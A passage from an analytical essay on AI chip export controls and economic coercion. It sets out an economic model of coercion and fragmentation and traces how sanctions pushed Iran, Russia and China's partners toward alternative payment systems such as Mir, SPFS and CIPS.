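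Tan argues that these causes work together. China's rise gives other countries an alternative, and sanctions give them a reason to use it. Sun argues that the loop runs whatever starts it. Even if Chinese firms copy American models simply because anyone can query them through an API, Washington responds with tighter controls, which increase dependence on subsidised chips. Sun also quotes the China analyst Kyle Chan, who told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026 that the controls had pushed China into an "accelerated" national effort to build its own chip industry, though "accelerated" implies that an effort was already under way.

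This evidence doesn't show how much of the exit comes from pressure. If pressure is the main cause, departures should jump after each new round of controls, most of all among countries that think they may be next. Steady growth in departures, concentrated among China's trading partners, would point to China's rise instead. Tan cites research finding that financial networks rarely return to their old shape after a shock, but the shocks include financial crises as well as sanctions. Otherwise Tan and Sun rely mostly on individual cases.

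If pressure drives users out, a government can keep them by applying less of it, but holding back gains little if Chinese industrial policy would have produced the alternative anyway. Sun does not recommend relaxing the controls, which would give Chinese firms better hardware and leave the subsidies in place.

### Resilience instead of a chokepoint

Policymakers could stop relying on the chokepoint for safety without first settling whether pressure drives users to build alternatives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences in which resilience, "the most neglected component today", becomes central. Resilience here means a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source.

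Kapoor and Narayanan's case rests more on AI getting cheaper than on users resenting sanctions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are public and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. Limiting who gets powerful AI (nonproliferation) would therefore need ever wider restrictions on open-weight models, API access and eventually research, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the policy.

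Supporters of customer checks would answer that large clusters of chips are a physical bottleneck. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* supports part of each side's case. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, so a government that wants to know who is working at the frontier can still look for a few very large customers. But the cost of reproducing any given ability falls fast. What needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, away from terrorists, a government would have to watch more and more people, even if the checks never drove a customer away.

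Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its general spread. In that time, she would screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help the operators of critical infrastructure prepare for AI-assisted attacks. She also accepts some friction, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, because it lengthens the buffer. Under this plan, the chokepoint provides time to build other defences.

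Kapoor and Narayanan would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay outsiders who report flaws. They point out that automated tools for finding software bugs have been freely available for years and came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit that the early internet was less secure, and that fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Building resilience is also politically difficult because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can act alone to restrict a few companies, which helps explain why governments turn to that chokepoint.

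Critics doubt that there will be enough time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that a leap in ability will follow. Toner concedes that her approach may fail if several new threats arrive within a few years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that releasing models openly could make a superintelligent system harder to control, though it also spreads defensive tools and reduces reliance on a few firms. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

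If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, the adaptation buffer is equally short, and no country can secure its hospitals or build a system for detecting new diseases in that time. Toner's partial answer is to forecast dangerous abilities before they arrive, so that work can start earlier. She thinks the warning signs for AI that helps novices make known pathogens have already appeared.

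## The case that restraint keeps users dependent

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan plan for a time when governments can no longer control who has powerful AI. A government could also try to delay that time by using its control sparingly, as Lew advised from experience in 2016. The economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) have since worked out the argument mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. They conclude that a country others depend on can do better by limiting its threats, because the others then have less reason to leave.

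They build on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 described how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. The same three authors explain his point in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Both sides gain from trade, but one side may need it far more, and the other can use that to make demands. Their model is about payments and other financial services, though they write that the same forces are at work in AI.

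### What a threat of exclusion is worth

The model has one dominant country, representing the United States, and many smaller ones. Banks in a smaller country can use the dominant country's payment system, a home network or a mix of the two. Events happen in a fixed order.

1. Each government sets policy for its own banks. It can tax or forbid the foreign system and subsidise the home network, and it cannot change these choices later.
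2. The dominant country makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The bank must hand over money or change how it does business, or else lose access to the dominant country's system.
3. The banks that accepted and the banks that refused go about their business, and profits follow.

The dominant country has no legal authority over a foreign bank, so it can only demand what the bank would rather give up than be cut off. Suppose a bank earns 100 with the American system and 70 with only its home network. It will accept a demand that costs it 25 and refuse one that costs it 35. Economists call this limit the participation constraint:

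profit with access − cost of the demands ≥ profit without access

Power is the gap between the two profits before the dominant country has asked for anything, which here is 30.

The demand can be for an action instead of money. Maggiori's slides *Geoeconomics* (2026) use the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest chips. Washington wanted ASML to stop selling to Chinese customers such as the chipmaker SMIC, and threatened to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. ASML relies on American suppliers, so it does better to obey as long as losing the Chinese sales costs it less than losing those supplies would.

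The bank can only take the offer or leave it, so the dominant country can ask for the whole gap. The bank then pays 30 and keeps 70, which is what it would have earned without the American system. The dominant country therefore wants a wider gap, which it can get by making its own system better or the alternative worse. The bank's government cares only about raising the 70.

### Why countries leave at a loss

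In the model, the dominant country's payment system improves with use anywhere in the world, while a home network improves only with use at home. One worldwide system is therefore efficient. But when everyone uses it, the home networks stay small and work poorly, which leaves banks without a good alternative and makes it dangerous to depend on the shared system.

The dominant country also has a motive to push dependence further than efficiency requires. In the model, it asks foreign banks to use their home networks less, to keep the alternative weak. Pressure on a few countries can weaken an alternative for everyone. Clayton and colleagues note that when the United States pressed European governments and firms to drop Huawei's 5G equipment, the technology became less attractive even to countries Washington could not pressure directly.

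At the start, the government chooses whether to let its banks use the American system. Suppose the home network would improve if all the country's banks used it, so that each would earn 75 there instead of 70. If the government allows the American system, each bank earns 100, hands over 30 and keeps 70. If it forbids the system, each bank keeps 75, so the government forbids it. The dominant country gets nothing, and each bank earns 75 when it could have earned 100. Every other government reasons the same way, and in the simplest version of the model they all leave the American system. They would all have done better if the dominant country had never been able to make threats.

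Clayton and colleagues treat complete departure as an extreme case. In the fuller version of their model, countries move away from whatever the dominant country controls without necessarily giving it up. Each departure makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain. *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

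Nobody in the model ever gets cut off. Banks accept the offer whenever they are allowed to. Governments leave because they expect bad terms, unlike the firm in the previous section, which built a second payment route to insure against exclusion. A government could therefore drive users away without excluding anyone, by making heavy use of the threat.

### What a promise is worth

Suppose the dominant country could bind itself, before the other governments choose their policies, to take no more than a tenth of what a bank earns with access. The bank would pay 10 and keep 90, more than the 75 it could earn at home, so its government would allow the American system. The dominant country would collect 10 instead of nothing, and the smaller country would be better off by 15.

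In this example, the banks would stay if the dominant country took any share below a quarter. They would also stay if it promised to take nothing, but then it would earn nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a small enough share keeps the banks in, provided the dominant country's system is so much better than the home network that banks would still choose it after paying.

A fixed share also removes the dominant country's reason to hold the home network back. The country profits from a weak home network when it takes the whole gap, but if it takes a tenth of a bank's earnings instead, it profits whenever the bank does well. In the model, banks then use the two systems just as they would if no country could coerce another.

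The promise does less to stop many countries from leaving. If other countries leave for their own reasons and the value of access falls from 100 to 80, a bank that pays a tenth of that value keeps 72. It could earn 75 at home, so its government now has a reason to leave even though it fully trusts the promise.

Clayton and colleagues see the institutions founded after the Second World War, such as the International Monetary Fund, as promises of this kind. By accepting rules that limited its own conduct, the United States kept other countries in a system it dominated. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) similarly describes the postwar order as serving central American interests while almost certainly improving on what came before. By the same reasoning, countries should pull back when the promise weakens. Clayton and colleagues think this is happening, and point to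 the much greater use of economic threats under Presidents Xi and Trump.

### How much the last few percent matter

The dominant country's power depends heavily on whether its target has any other supplier. Suppose a country buys some input from several foreign suppliers, and the dominant country can make some of them stop selling. The paper gives a formula for how much the cost of the foreign input then rises. It is multiplied by

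(1 / (1 − share withdrawn))^(1 / (elasticity − 1))

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. With an elasticity of 3, if a supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to a rival's, its sales fall by about 3 percent relative to the rival's. The exponent in the formula is then one half, so losing suppliers with 95 percent of the market multiplies the cost by the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Losing 85 percent multiplies it by 2.6, and losing 50 percent by 1.4. These figures include the cost of using less suitable suppliers, so they apply even if the remaining suppliers don't raise their prices.

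But they overstate the damage because a firm can turn to domestic suppliers, and the input may be a small part of its budget. The paper's full formula accounts for both. The table below applies it to a firm that spends 5 percent of its budget on the input and buys a fifth of that abroad. As in the paper, domestic and foreign suppliers are harder to swap for each other than two foreign ones (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5 here), and a 1 percent rise in the cost of all a firm's inputs lowers its profit by about 4 percent.

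| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Cost of the foreign input | Cost of the input from all sources | Lost profit (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 4.5 times as high | up 25 percent | 4.5 |
| 85 percent | 2.6 times as high | up 17 percent | 3.1 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 times as high | up 7 percent | 1.3 |

Log points are close to percentages when they are small. In this example, a dominant country whose share falls from 95 to 85 percent loses almost a third of its power. Each of those ten percentage points reduces its power about two and a half times as much as each of the next thirty-five. Power falls fastest at the start, but less steeply than the raw cost factors suggest.

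It falls faster in finance, because financial services are harder to replace. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.78 for them and 6 for everything else. They report that the average country spends 5 percent of its budget on finance and buys 17 percent of that abroad. With those figures, the formula gives a loss of 26 points when the dominant country controls 99 percent of the foreign supply, 11.5 points at 90 percent and 7.7 points at 80 percent. They call the drop from 90 to 80 percent "an enormous loss of power", which is a strong description of a fall of about a third. The fall is larger when an alternative grows from 1 percent of the market to 10.

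Clayton and colleagues use this to argue that an alternative payment system with a tenth of the market could protect a medium-sized country from much of the pressure the United States and its allies can apply, even though it would hardly affect the dollar's place in the world economy. They are disputing a common view in Washington that China's payment system is too small to matter.

Clayton and colleagues illustrate this with Russia. After the sanctions of 2014, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 percent, and Russia also bought fewer such services abroad. Together these changes roughly halved the estimated financial power over Russia. The lower share alone would have cut it by about a third. But the data are poor, and in another dataset the share hardly changes, so they do not consider the evidence conclusive.

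### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

Their main estimates use 2019 data and compare two groups of countries. The American-led group includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Chinese-led group includes Russia, Belarus, Iran and Syria. On average, the American-led group supplies 78 percent of the financial services a country buys abroad and 54 percent of the other goods and services it imports. China alone supplies 5 percent of the financial services and 12 percent of the rest.

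Finance therefore gives the United States and its allies far more power than its small share of most budgets would suggest. If they cut off Israel completely, its firms would lose about 17 points of profit, half of it through finance. Singapore's would lose 34 points (about 29 percent), two-fifths of it through finance. China's power comes almost entirely from goods. China could cost Vietnam's firms 6.8 points, less than 0.1 of it through finance.

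China would lose only 4.2 points if the whole American-led group cut it off, because it makes so much at home. But it may depend much more heavily on imports of particular products. The main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services, so the effect of a shortage of advanced chips is lost in the average. They also measure losses after firms have had time to find substitutes, and an abrupt cut-off would hurt more at first.

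The paper doesn't estimate how easily AI users can switch suppliers, which greatly affects how much power a government gains by controlling the supply. With the paper's elasticity for ordinary goods, losing 95 percent of the foreign supply raises its cost by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.5. If AI models are about as interchangeable as manufactured goods, a government that controls nearly all of them has much less power than one that controls nearly all dollar payments.

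### Keeping China on American chips

Governments already use chips to apply pressure more than they use any other product. Maggiori and colleagues used AI models to find mentions of export controls in companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. They report that 45 percent of the controls worked through the semiconductor supply chain, and that the United States imposed 63 percent of the controls and China was the target of 64 percent.

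In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration took the opposite approach and allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 to China, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier American limits, and it was well suited to running finished models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

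The model supports the argument. When a Chinese developer buys from Nvidia instead of a Chinese chipmaker, the chipmaker has less money and experience with which to improve. Clayton and colleagues describe a similar strategy in Chinese manufacturing, where cheap exports discourage other countries from building their own factories and leave them dependent on China.

But restraint works by convincing buyers that the seller won't exploit their dependence, whereas Lutnick announced that creating dependence was the purpose. Chinese officials soon told developers not to buy the H20, much as a government in the model does when it expects coercion.

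Security experts and former officials from the first Trump administration wrote to Lutnick to object to the chip sales to China, calling them "a strategic misstep that endangers the United States' economic and military edge". One argument for their position is that China's dependence on American chips protects the United States only if Washington is willing to withhold them. If it never does, for fear that China will switch to its own chips, China gets the computing power and the United States gets only the revenue. But withholding them can work only once or twice before China stops relying on them.

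The model supports the first half of this objection, since a promise to demand nothing keeps customers but yields nothing. Its answer to the second half is a small demand that customers meet continuously. That is difficult with chips sold outright, because the buyer keeps them and the seller can only refuse the next order. It is easier with rented chips, because the provider can ask for identity checks and records for as long as the customer stays. Egan and Heim proposed this for Chinese cloud customers in 2023.

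A deeper disagreement is over whether access weakens the alternative. In the model it always does, because the home network never handles a payment that goes through the American system. AI access can weaken the alternative or strengthen it. H20 sales take business from Chinese chipmakers, but they also give Chinese developers more computing power for their own models. API access to an American model lets those developers improve their models further through distillation. A customer can therefore use a period of dependence to become independent.

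The fuller version of the model can account for this worry because the dominant country can care about more than money. It may also want to shrink a foreign activity that threatens it, such as military research. If American chips support that activity, keeping China dependent has a drawback that the simple version leaves out. Huang's policy makes sense if the sales hold back Chinese chipmakers more than they help Chinese AI developers, but the model cannot determine which effect is larger.

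### Whether anyone would believe the promise

Clayton and colleagues assume that the dominant country is bound by its promise. If nothing enforces the promise, then once other governments have let their banks depend on the American system, the dominant country can collect 30 by breaking the promise and only 10 by keeping it. A government that foresees this will ignore the promise and forbid its banks to use the system.

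American policy on AI chips has given foreign buyers little reason to trust it. According to Phenomenal World, the Trump administration rescinded the rules that Nvidia had designed the H20 to meet, blocked the chip anyway, and then let it through. The Commerce Department's licence rule of November 2026 tightened controls on rented chips. The policies changed too often for buyers to plan around them, even if they believed each official was sincere.

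Iran is an older example. In the Macro Musings podcast interview *Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on Geoeconomics and its Policy Implications*, the host recalled that European firms and banks began doing business with Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so firms that had relied on the deal had to withdraw.

Promises are more believable when breaking them takes more than a change of mind. After SWIFT split its processing into two zones, European banks no longer had to trust Washington's intentions, because US subpoenas could not reach their messages. Reports to a customer's own government and sealed computing, two of Heim and colleagues' proposals for cloud computing, would work similarly.

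A law could also limit a president's discretion if it set narrow grounds for cutting customers off. The Remote Access Security Act would do little to limit that discretion, because its test of "serious risk" is broad.

Even a promise of restraint that everyone believed would not keep countries fully dependent. A small alternative provides much of the available protection, so a cautious country can stay mostly on the American system and still pay for a modest second one. Clayton and colleagues recommend this approach to smaller countries, advising them to diversify in the few sectors where they are most exposed. Restraint might then stop an alternative from growing from 10 to 50 percent of the market, but it would do less to stop it from reaching 10 percent, and the dominant country loses power fastest as the alternative grows to that size.

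### Enforcing against a few

A dominant country can show restraint and still cut off some users. Clayton and colleagues advise dominant countries to keep coercion for "clear and limited purposes". One way is selective enforcement, in which a government excludes the few users who break a published rule and leaves everyone else alone. In the model, the dominant country loses nothing by excluding one small bank, because the rest of the system works as before.

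Other users may even benefit. On Macro Musings, Maggiori compared a dominant country to a global police force. An investor may refuse to build a mine abroad for fear that the host government will seize it. If a powerful country can threaten to withdraw loans and trade together, the host government has good reason to leave the mine alone, so the investor builds it and both sides gain. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) made this case formally in an earlier *Econometrica* paper. Honest customers of a cloud provider might similarly welcome rules that remove hackers who use its servers to attack them.

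A clear rule also lowers the risk that ordinary users perceive. If the firm in the previous section knew that the government excluded only companies that supply foreign armies, and it supplied none, it could estimate its risk as close to zero and save the cost of a second payment route.

The government cannot offer the same reassurance to a company that does supply a foreign army. That company's risk stays high however gently the government treats everyone else, so it still has as much reason to leave. Selective enforcement can therefore keep the great majority of customers but lose the ones the government most wants to watch. Some of those may stay because they have nowhere else to go or think they can hide.

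### Oversight that only watches

Most customer checks are much less burdensome than the demands in the model. For an honest company, proving its identity might be a burden of 1 on the scale where access is worth 100. Suppose alternatives improve until the company could earn 97 without the American provider. The provider's government could no longer make it give up a Chinese customer worth 10, but the company would still accept the identity check to keep the extra 3. The ability to monitor users can therefore last longer than most of the power to coerce them.

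The government's ability to watch users also shrinks more slowly than its power over them. If a tenth of users move to another provider, the government loses sight of that tenth, but its power over all users may fall by much more. This is reassuring only if the users who leave are typical. A company with a secret weapons programme might lose 50 by being identified, so it will leave long before the honest companies do.

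Monitoring is also a greater burden when users fear what will follow. The records that a provider collects about its customers are the same ones a government needs to decide whom to cut off. A customer who doubts that the government will stop at monitoring has to count the risk of being cut off among the drawbacks of being monitored. Customers therefore have no more reason to believe a promise only to monitor them than a promise not to cut them off.

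A government may pay for an alternative to American cloud providers even if its companies keep using them. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a dominant country may find it easier to pressure private firms than governments, because a firm takes less account of the wider effects of giving in. A cloud customer that accepts an identity check is thinking about its own paperwork, while its government may be thinking about the whole country's dependence on those providers.

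Two features of the model fit AI less well than payments. A government in the model has no reason to restrict the foreign system if prices are fixed and there are no network effects or economies of scale, because the restriction would not improve the home system. A downloaded AI model is useful even to a single user, so one country's departure need not lead others to leave, although each country can also leave more easily.

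The model also has only one dominant country, and Clayton and colleagues leave competition between several to future research. Chinese AI developers are improving their models and giving many of them away, regardless of what Washington promises. If an alternative improves until it is worth 95 to a user, that user would leave an American service worth 100 even if Washington promised to take only a tenth of its value. Washington would have to ask for less than 5, which might still cover an identity check but not much else.

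## What sanctions did to payment systems, and how fast

Economic theory can explain why a country might leave a payment system, but not how long that takes. The best evidence on timing comes from Iran, whose banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, and Russia, which began losing access to Western finance in 2014. China has faced no comparable cut-off, but it began building alternatives early, and Iran and Russia now rely on them.

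### Iran in 2012, 2016 and 2018

SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks in March 2012, more than three years before China opened its CIPS payment system, so traders had to improvise. The banks were reconnecting to SWIFT within weeks of the nuclear deal taking effect in January 2016, even though many large European banks still refused to deal with them for fear of American penalties that remained in force.

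Iran is the only one of these countries whose banks regained access for a time, so it is the only direct test of whether workarounds outlast the pressure that caused them. But because Iran's workarounds, barter and middlemen, were expensive, the fact that they ended is weak evidence of what would happen to a purpose-built system.

After the United States left the deal in May 2018, SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, suspended Iranian banks again that November. This time the European Union wanted the deal to survive and had forbidden European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. But the United States had threatened to penalise SWIFT, and it gave way.

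France, Germany and Britain responded by registering a company called INSTEX in Paris in January 2019. They designed it to let Europe trade with Iran without sending money there. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to an Iranian hospital, and a French firm buys pistachios from an Iranian grower. The French buyer pays the German seller through INSTEX, and a twin company in Iran arranges for the hospital to pay the grower. No payment crosses Iran's border, so American banks have nothing to freeze.

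INSTEX completed its first transaction, a sale of medical goods to Iran, in March 2020, 22 months after the American withdrawal. It never completed another, and its owners closed it in 2023. The scheme needed Iranian exports to balance European ones, but Europe had stopped buying Iran's main export, oil. It also did not address European companies' larger fear of losing American customers if Washington objected to their business in Iran, whatever route the money took.

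### Russia's own cards and messages

Sanctions first disrupted Russian payments in March 2014. After Russia annexed Crimea, American sanctions led Visa and Mastercard to stop serving several Russian banks. Those banks' customers could no longer use their cards even in Russian shops, because the two American networks also handled purchases inside Russia.

The Russian government set up a national payment processor that July. From 2015 it made Visa and Mastercard send their domestic Russian payments through the new processor, which launched its own card, Mir, that December. Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working in Russian shops, because the payments were already processed in Russia. Russia had built the substitute in less than two years, about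 six years before it needed all of it.

Mir did much worse abroad, where foreign banks had to agree to accept it. Several Turkish banks dropped it in September 2022 after the US Treasury warned of penalties. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned Mir's operator, according to *Russia's weak spot* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW.

Russia's own messaging system, SPFS, took longer. The central bank started work on it in 2014, and a company first used it to make a payment in December 2017. Russia made more use of SPFS after the West disconnected several major Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022, but Georgetown Security Studies Review describes the system as still modest, with much of its traffic inside the country. A government can order only its own banks to join a network. In November 2024 the US Treasury made joining riskier for foreign banks by warning that it would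 treat membership of SPFS as a red flag.

### Russian importers switch to yuan

After 2022, Russia's foreign trade relied much more on the Chinese yuan than on any payment system Russia had built. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2025), in *Exorbitant Privilege and Economic Sanctions*, traced the change through Russian customs records from 2016 to 2023. The records give the seller's country and the invoice currency, and there are more than 12 million of them for 2022 alone. The share of Russia's imports invoiced in yuan, by value, rose from 3.7 percent in the second half of 2021 to 36.3 percent two years later. For goods from China, it rose from 28 to 82 percent, and the yuan overtook the dollar in that trade before the end of 2022.

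After the invasion Russia also bought more from China and less from Europe, which would have raised the yuan's share even if no firm had changed the currency it used. Chupilkin and colleagues attribute 7.8 percentage points of the 33.6-point rise to this shift in trade and the other 25.8 to changes in invoicing currency within trade with the same countries. Individual importers switching currency account for 21.8 of those 25.8 points.

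To find out what drove the switch, the researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed over the same period. For example, a Russian firm might buy the same kind of valve from China and from Germany. If its Chinese invoices move from dollars to yuan after March 2022 and its German ones hardly change, the method measures the effect as the difference between those two changes. Because the comparison stays within one firm, one product and one month, it excludes anything that affected all of the firm's purchases of that product equally, such as trouble at its bank.

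On this measure, the yuan's share of purchases from China rose 24 points more than its share of purchases from sanctioning countries, while the dollar's share fell 23 points more. In purchases from other neutral countries, such as India and Turkey, the yuan gained about 4 points and the dollar lost 7. These figures cover only firms that kept importing the same product from the same country. When Chupilkin and colleagues also counted firms that entered or left the market, the yuan's gain on Chinese goods was close to 40 points.

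The same method gives some idea of why traders switched. The dollar lost extra ground in sanctioned industrial goods and goods with military uses, which American officials watched most closely, but not in sanctioned luxury goods. This suggests some traders chose the yuan because it was harder for Washington to trace. Cost mattered too. Smaller importers switched most, and one bank in Russia was reportedly charging a 50 percent commission on incoming dollar transfers by the autumn of 2023. The yuan also did better, by about 4.5 points, in countries whose central banks had a standing arrangement to obtain yuan from China's central bank.

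The customs data show which currency an invoice used but not which network carried the payment, which also matters for oversight, and they stop in 2023. The dollar was still in use, though its share of Russian imports as a third-country currency, used by neither buyer nor seller at home, fell from 41 to 28 percent. Trade between Russia and China has since shifted further, and Georgetown Security Studies Review puts the share now settled in roubles and yuan at between 90 and 99 percent.

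Russian importers could switch to yuan within a year because most of what they needed already existed. Some Chinese sellers had been invoicing them in yuan before the war, CIPS had been running for more than six years, and large Chinese state banks had branches in Russia. By contrast, Russia had to build Mir and SPFS from scratch.

### Foreign banks under threat

None of these yuan payments went through American banks, so the United States used President Biden's December 2023 order to threaten the foreign banks that handled them.

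Banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia were soon delaying or refusing Russian payments, according to reports noted by Cleary Gottlieb, an American law firm. By May 2024, China's three large state banks were reportedly turning away sanctioned Russian firms, according to *Putin goes to China; US sanctions affect Chinese and Russian bilateral trade* (2024), a bulletin from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Many Chinese banks had stopped taking even yuan from Russian firms, and others asked both buyer and seller for extensive paperwork showing what the money was for. The threat of sanctions had made Chinese banks do checks that American banks could no longer do, although the paperwork stayed in China.

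The yuan's share of Russian trade fell as a result. Newsweek reported that it dropped from just over 40 percent of export payments in January 2024 to just over 30 percent in the March data, and from 38.5 to 32.3 percent of import payments. The Bell's *Secondary sanctions & Russia's falling imports* found that Russia's imports from some of its biggest trading partners were down by about a third in the first quarter. OSW reports that the Bank of China's Russian branch cut its net assets by about 40 percent. When Washington added the Shanghai branch of the Russian bank VTB to its sanctions list, Chinese state institutions stopped working with it, although it had been central to trade between the two countries.

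The traders then found other ways to pay. Small banks near the border, with few foreign connections to lose, took over some payments. Some Russian firms registered subsidiaries with bank accounts in third countries. Others used platforms that matched Russian importers with exporters who held "clean" yuan inside China. OSW estimates that the yuan's share of import payments was back to around 40 percent by June. Chinese exports to Russia, which had fallen by more than a tenth in March and April, were 10 percent above the previous year's level in August. Russia's total imports fell about 8 percent in the first eight months of 2024.

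Some of the drop in Chinese exports to Russia had nothing to do with banks. BOFIT notes that Russians had rushed to buy Chinese cars in 2023, before a customs loophole closed, so car sales in early 2024 were bound to look weak. By August 2025, BOFIT judged that Russian and Chinese firms had generally found suitable ways to pay. *While China's car exports to Russia collapse, other exports continue to grow* (BOFIT, 2025) reports that Chinese exports other than cars rose 4 percent in the first half of that year and that sales of industrial robots doubled. Car exports had halved, mainly because Russia had raised fees on imported vehicles.

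The chokepoint still hurt Russian traders after they had stopped using it, but the pressure weakened. The drop in trade was mostly over within about eight months, though higher costs and slower deliveries remained, especially for small Russian companies. That May, Carnegie Endowment (2024) forecast that the yuan payment system would stay even if the war ended and Russia repaired its ties with the West. Nobody has yet been able to test that forecast.

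### CIPS from 2015 to 2026

CIPS is the only one of these systems that foreign banks have joined in large numbers. Before it opened, banks sent instructions for cross-border yuan payments mainly over SWIFT and settled them through China's domestic payment network (Yicai Global, 2025). CIPS started in October 2015 with 19 direct participants, which are banks that hold an account in the system and can send and receive messages through it. Other banks take part indirectly, through a direct participant.

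The number of direct participants rose from 139 in 2024 to 193 by the end of 2025, a date given in *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand* (Zhou, 2026). It rose by only one in the first three months of 2026, according to FXC Intelligence, which tracks payments, and then by 17 in the next five. The state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) counted 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants at the end of August (*规模稳步增长，服务更多场景*, 2026). SWIFT still has about six times as many members as both groups combined, though it carries messages in every currency.

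The value of payments through CIPS has grown unevenly. It was about 175 trillion yuan in 2024, over 40 percent more than the year before, according to García Herrero in *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*. In the first ten months of 2026 it was 182.8 trillion yuan, or about $27.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). That already exceeds the total for all of 2025, so growth in 2025 was at most about 4 percent. If the 2026 pace holds through December, this year's growth will be at least 20 percent.

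### Yuan payments that SWIFT no longer counts

Over the same period, the yuan seemed to be losing ground. Its share of payments on SWIFT fell from a record 4.74 percent in July 2024 (Ma, *South China Morning Post*) to 2.47 percent by October 2025 (Swift, *RMB Tracker*, 2025).

Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, explains why the falling share need not mean falling use. CIPS moves the money, but for years most of its payments, an estimated 80 percent in 2022, also needed a SWIFT message with the instructions. Direct participants can send the instructions over CIPS instead, so as more banks become direct participants, more messages move off SWIFT.

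Suppose banks make 100 payments in yuan through CIPS and send SWIFT messages for 80 of them. Later they make 150 payments but send SWIFT messages for only half. SWIFT's count falls from 80 to 75, so use of the yuan appears to have dropped by about 6 percent when it has risen by half.

It is hard to tell how far this shift has gone. Steil infers it from the rise in CIPS payments and direct participants, without a count of the messages. *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, an article from 2026, still puts the share of CIPS transactions that rely on SWIFT at over 80 percent. If so, very little has moved, though the figure may repeat the older estimate. Monthly figures also fluctuate for other reasons. The value of yuan payments on SWIFT fell by 22 percent between September and October 2025, far too fast for banks to have changed networks. The long Chinese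 public holiday in October is a likelier cause.

China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, has provided better evidence for the shift. *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026) reports his estimate that the yuan makes up 6 to 7 percent of world payments when CIPS and transfers inside banks' own networks are counted, compared with 3 to 4 percent in SWIFT's data. By those figures, SWIFT's data leaves out roughly half of all yuan payments. However, Pan has an interest in a high number, and a transfer between two branches of the same bank may never have needed SWIFT.

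When payment messages move from SWIFT to CIPS, Western governments lose a record outside China of who paid whom, because CIPS keeps its records under Chinese authority. This loss is limited, since American access to SWIFT's data covers investigations of terrorist financing and never extended to yuan trade in general. Many of the new direct participants in CIPS are also foreign banks, whose own regulators can still ask for their books. Western governments also lose the ability to stop the payment. Two banks that rely on SWIFT for their instructions cannot easily pay each other once it disconnects one of them, even in yuan, but they can continue if both can use CIPS for messages.

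### The war in Iran

Demand for yuan payments jumped after the United States attacked Iran in early 2026. FXC Intelligence reports that the average daily value on CIPS reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March, 20 percent more than a year earlier. Asia Business Daily's *The Iran War Boosts the Yuan*, citing the Shanghai Securities News, reports that the system carried a record 1.22 trillion yuan on 8 April. By May the daily average had fallen to 674 billion yuan, only 5 percent above the previous May.

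Iran found a new way to earn yuan during the conflict, when it demanded yuan or cryptocurrency from ships in return for safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. The article on mBridge, a digital-currency payment platform that China's central bank helped create, also cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Iran had used yuan payment networks to settle most of its oil sales to China. Iran therefore gained a working payment route for its most important export within seven years of SWIFT's second suspension, but it built almost none of that route itself and depends on China to keep it open.

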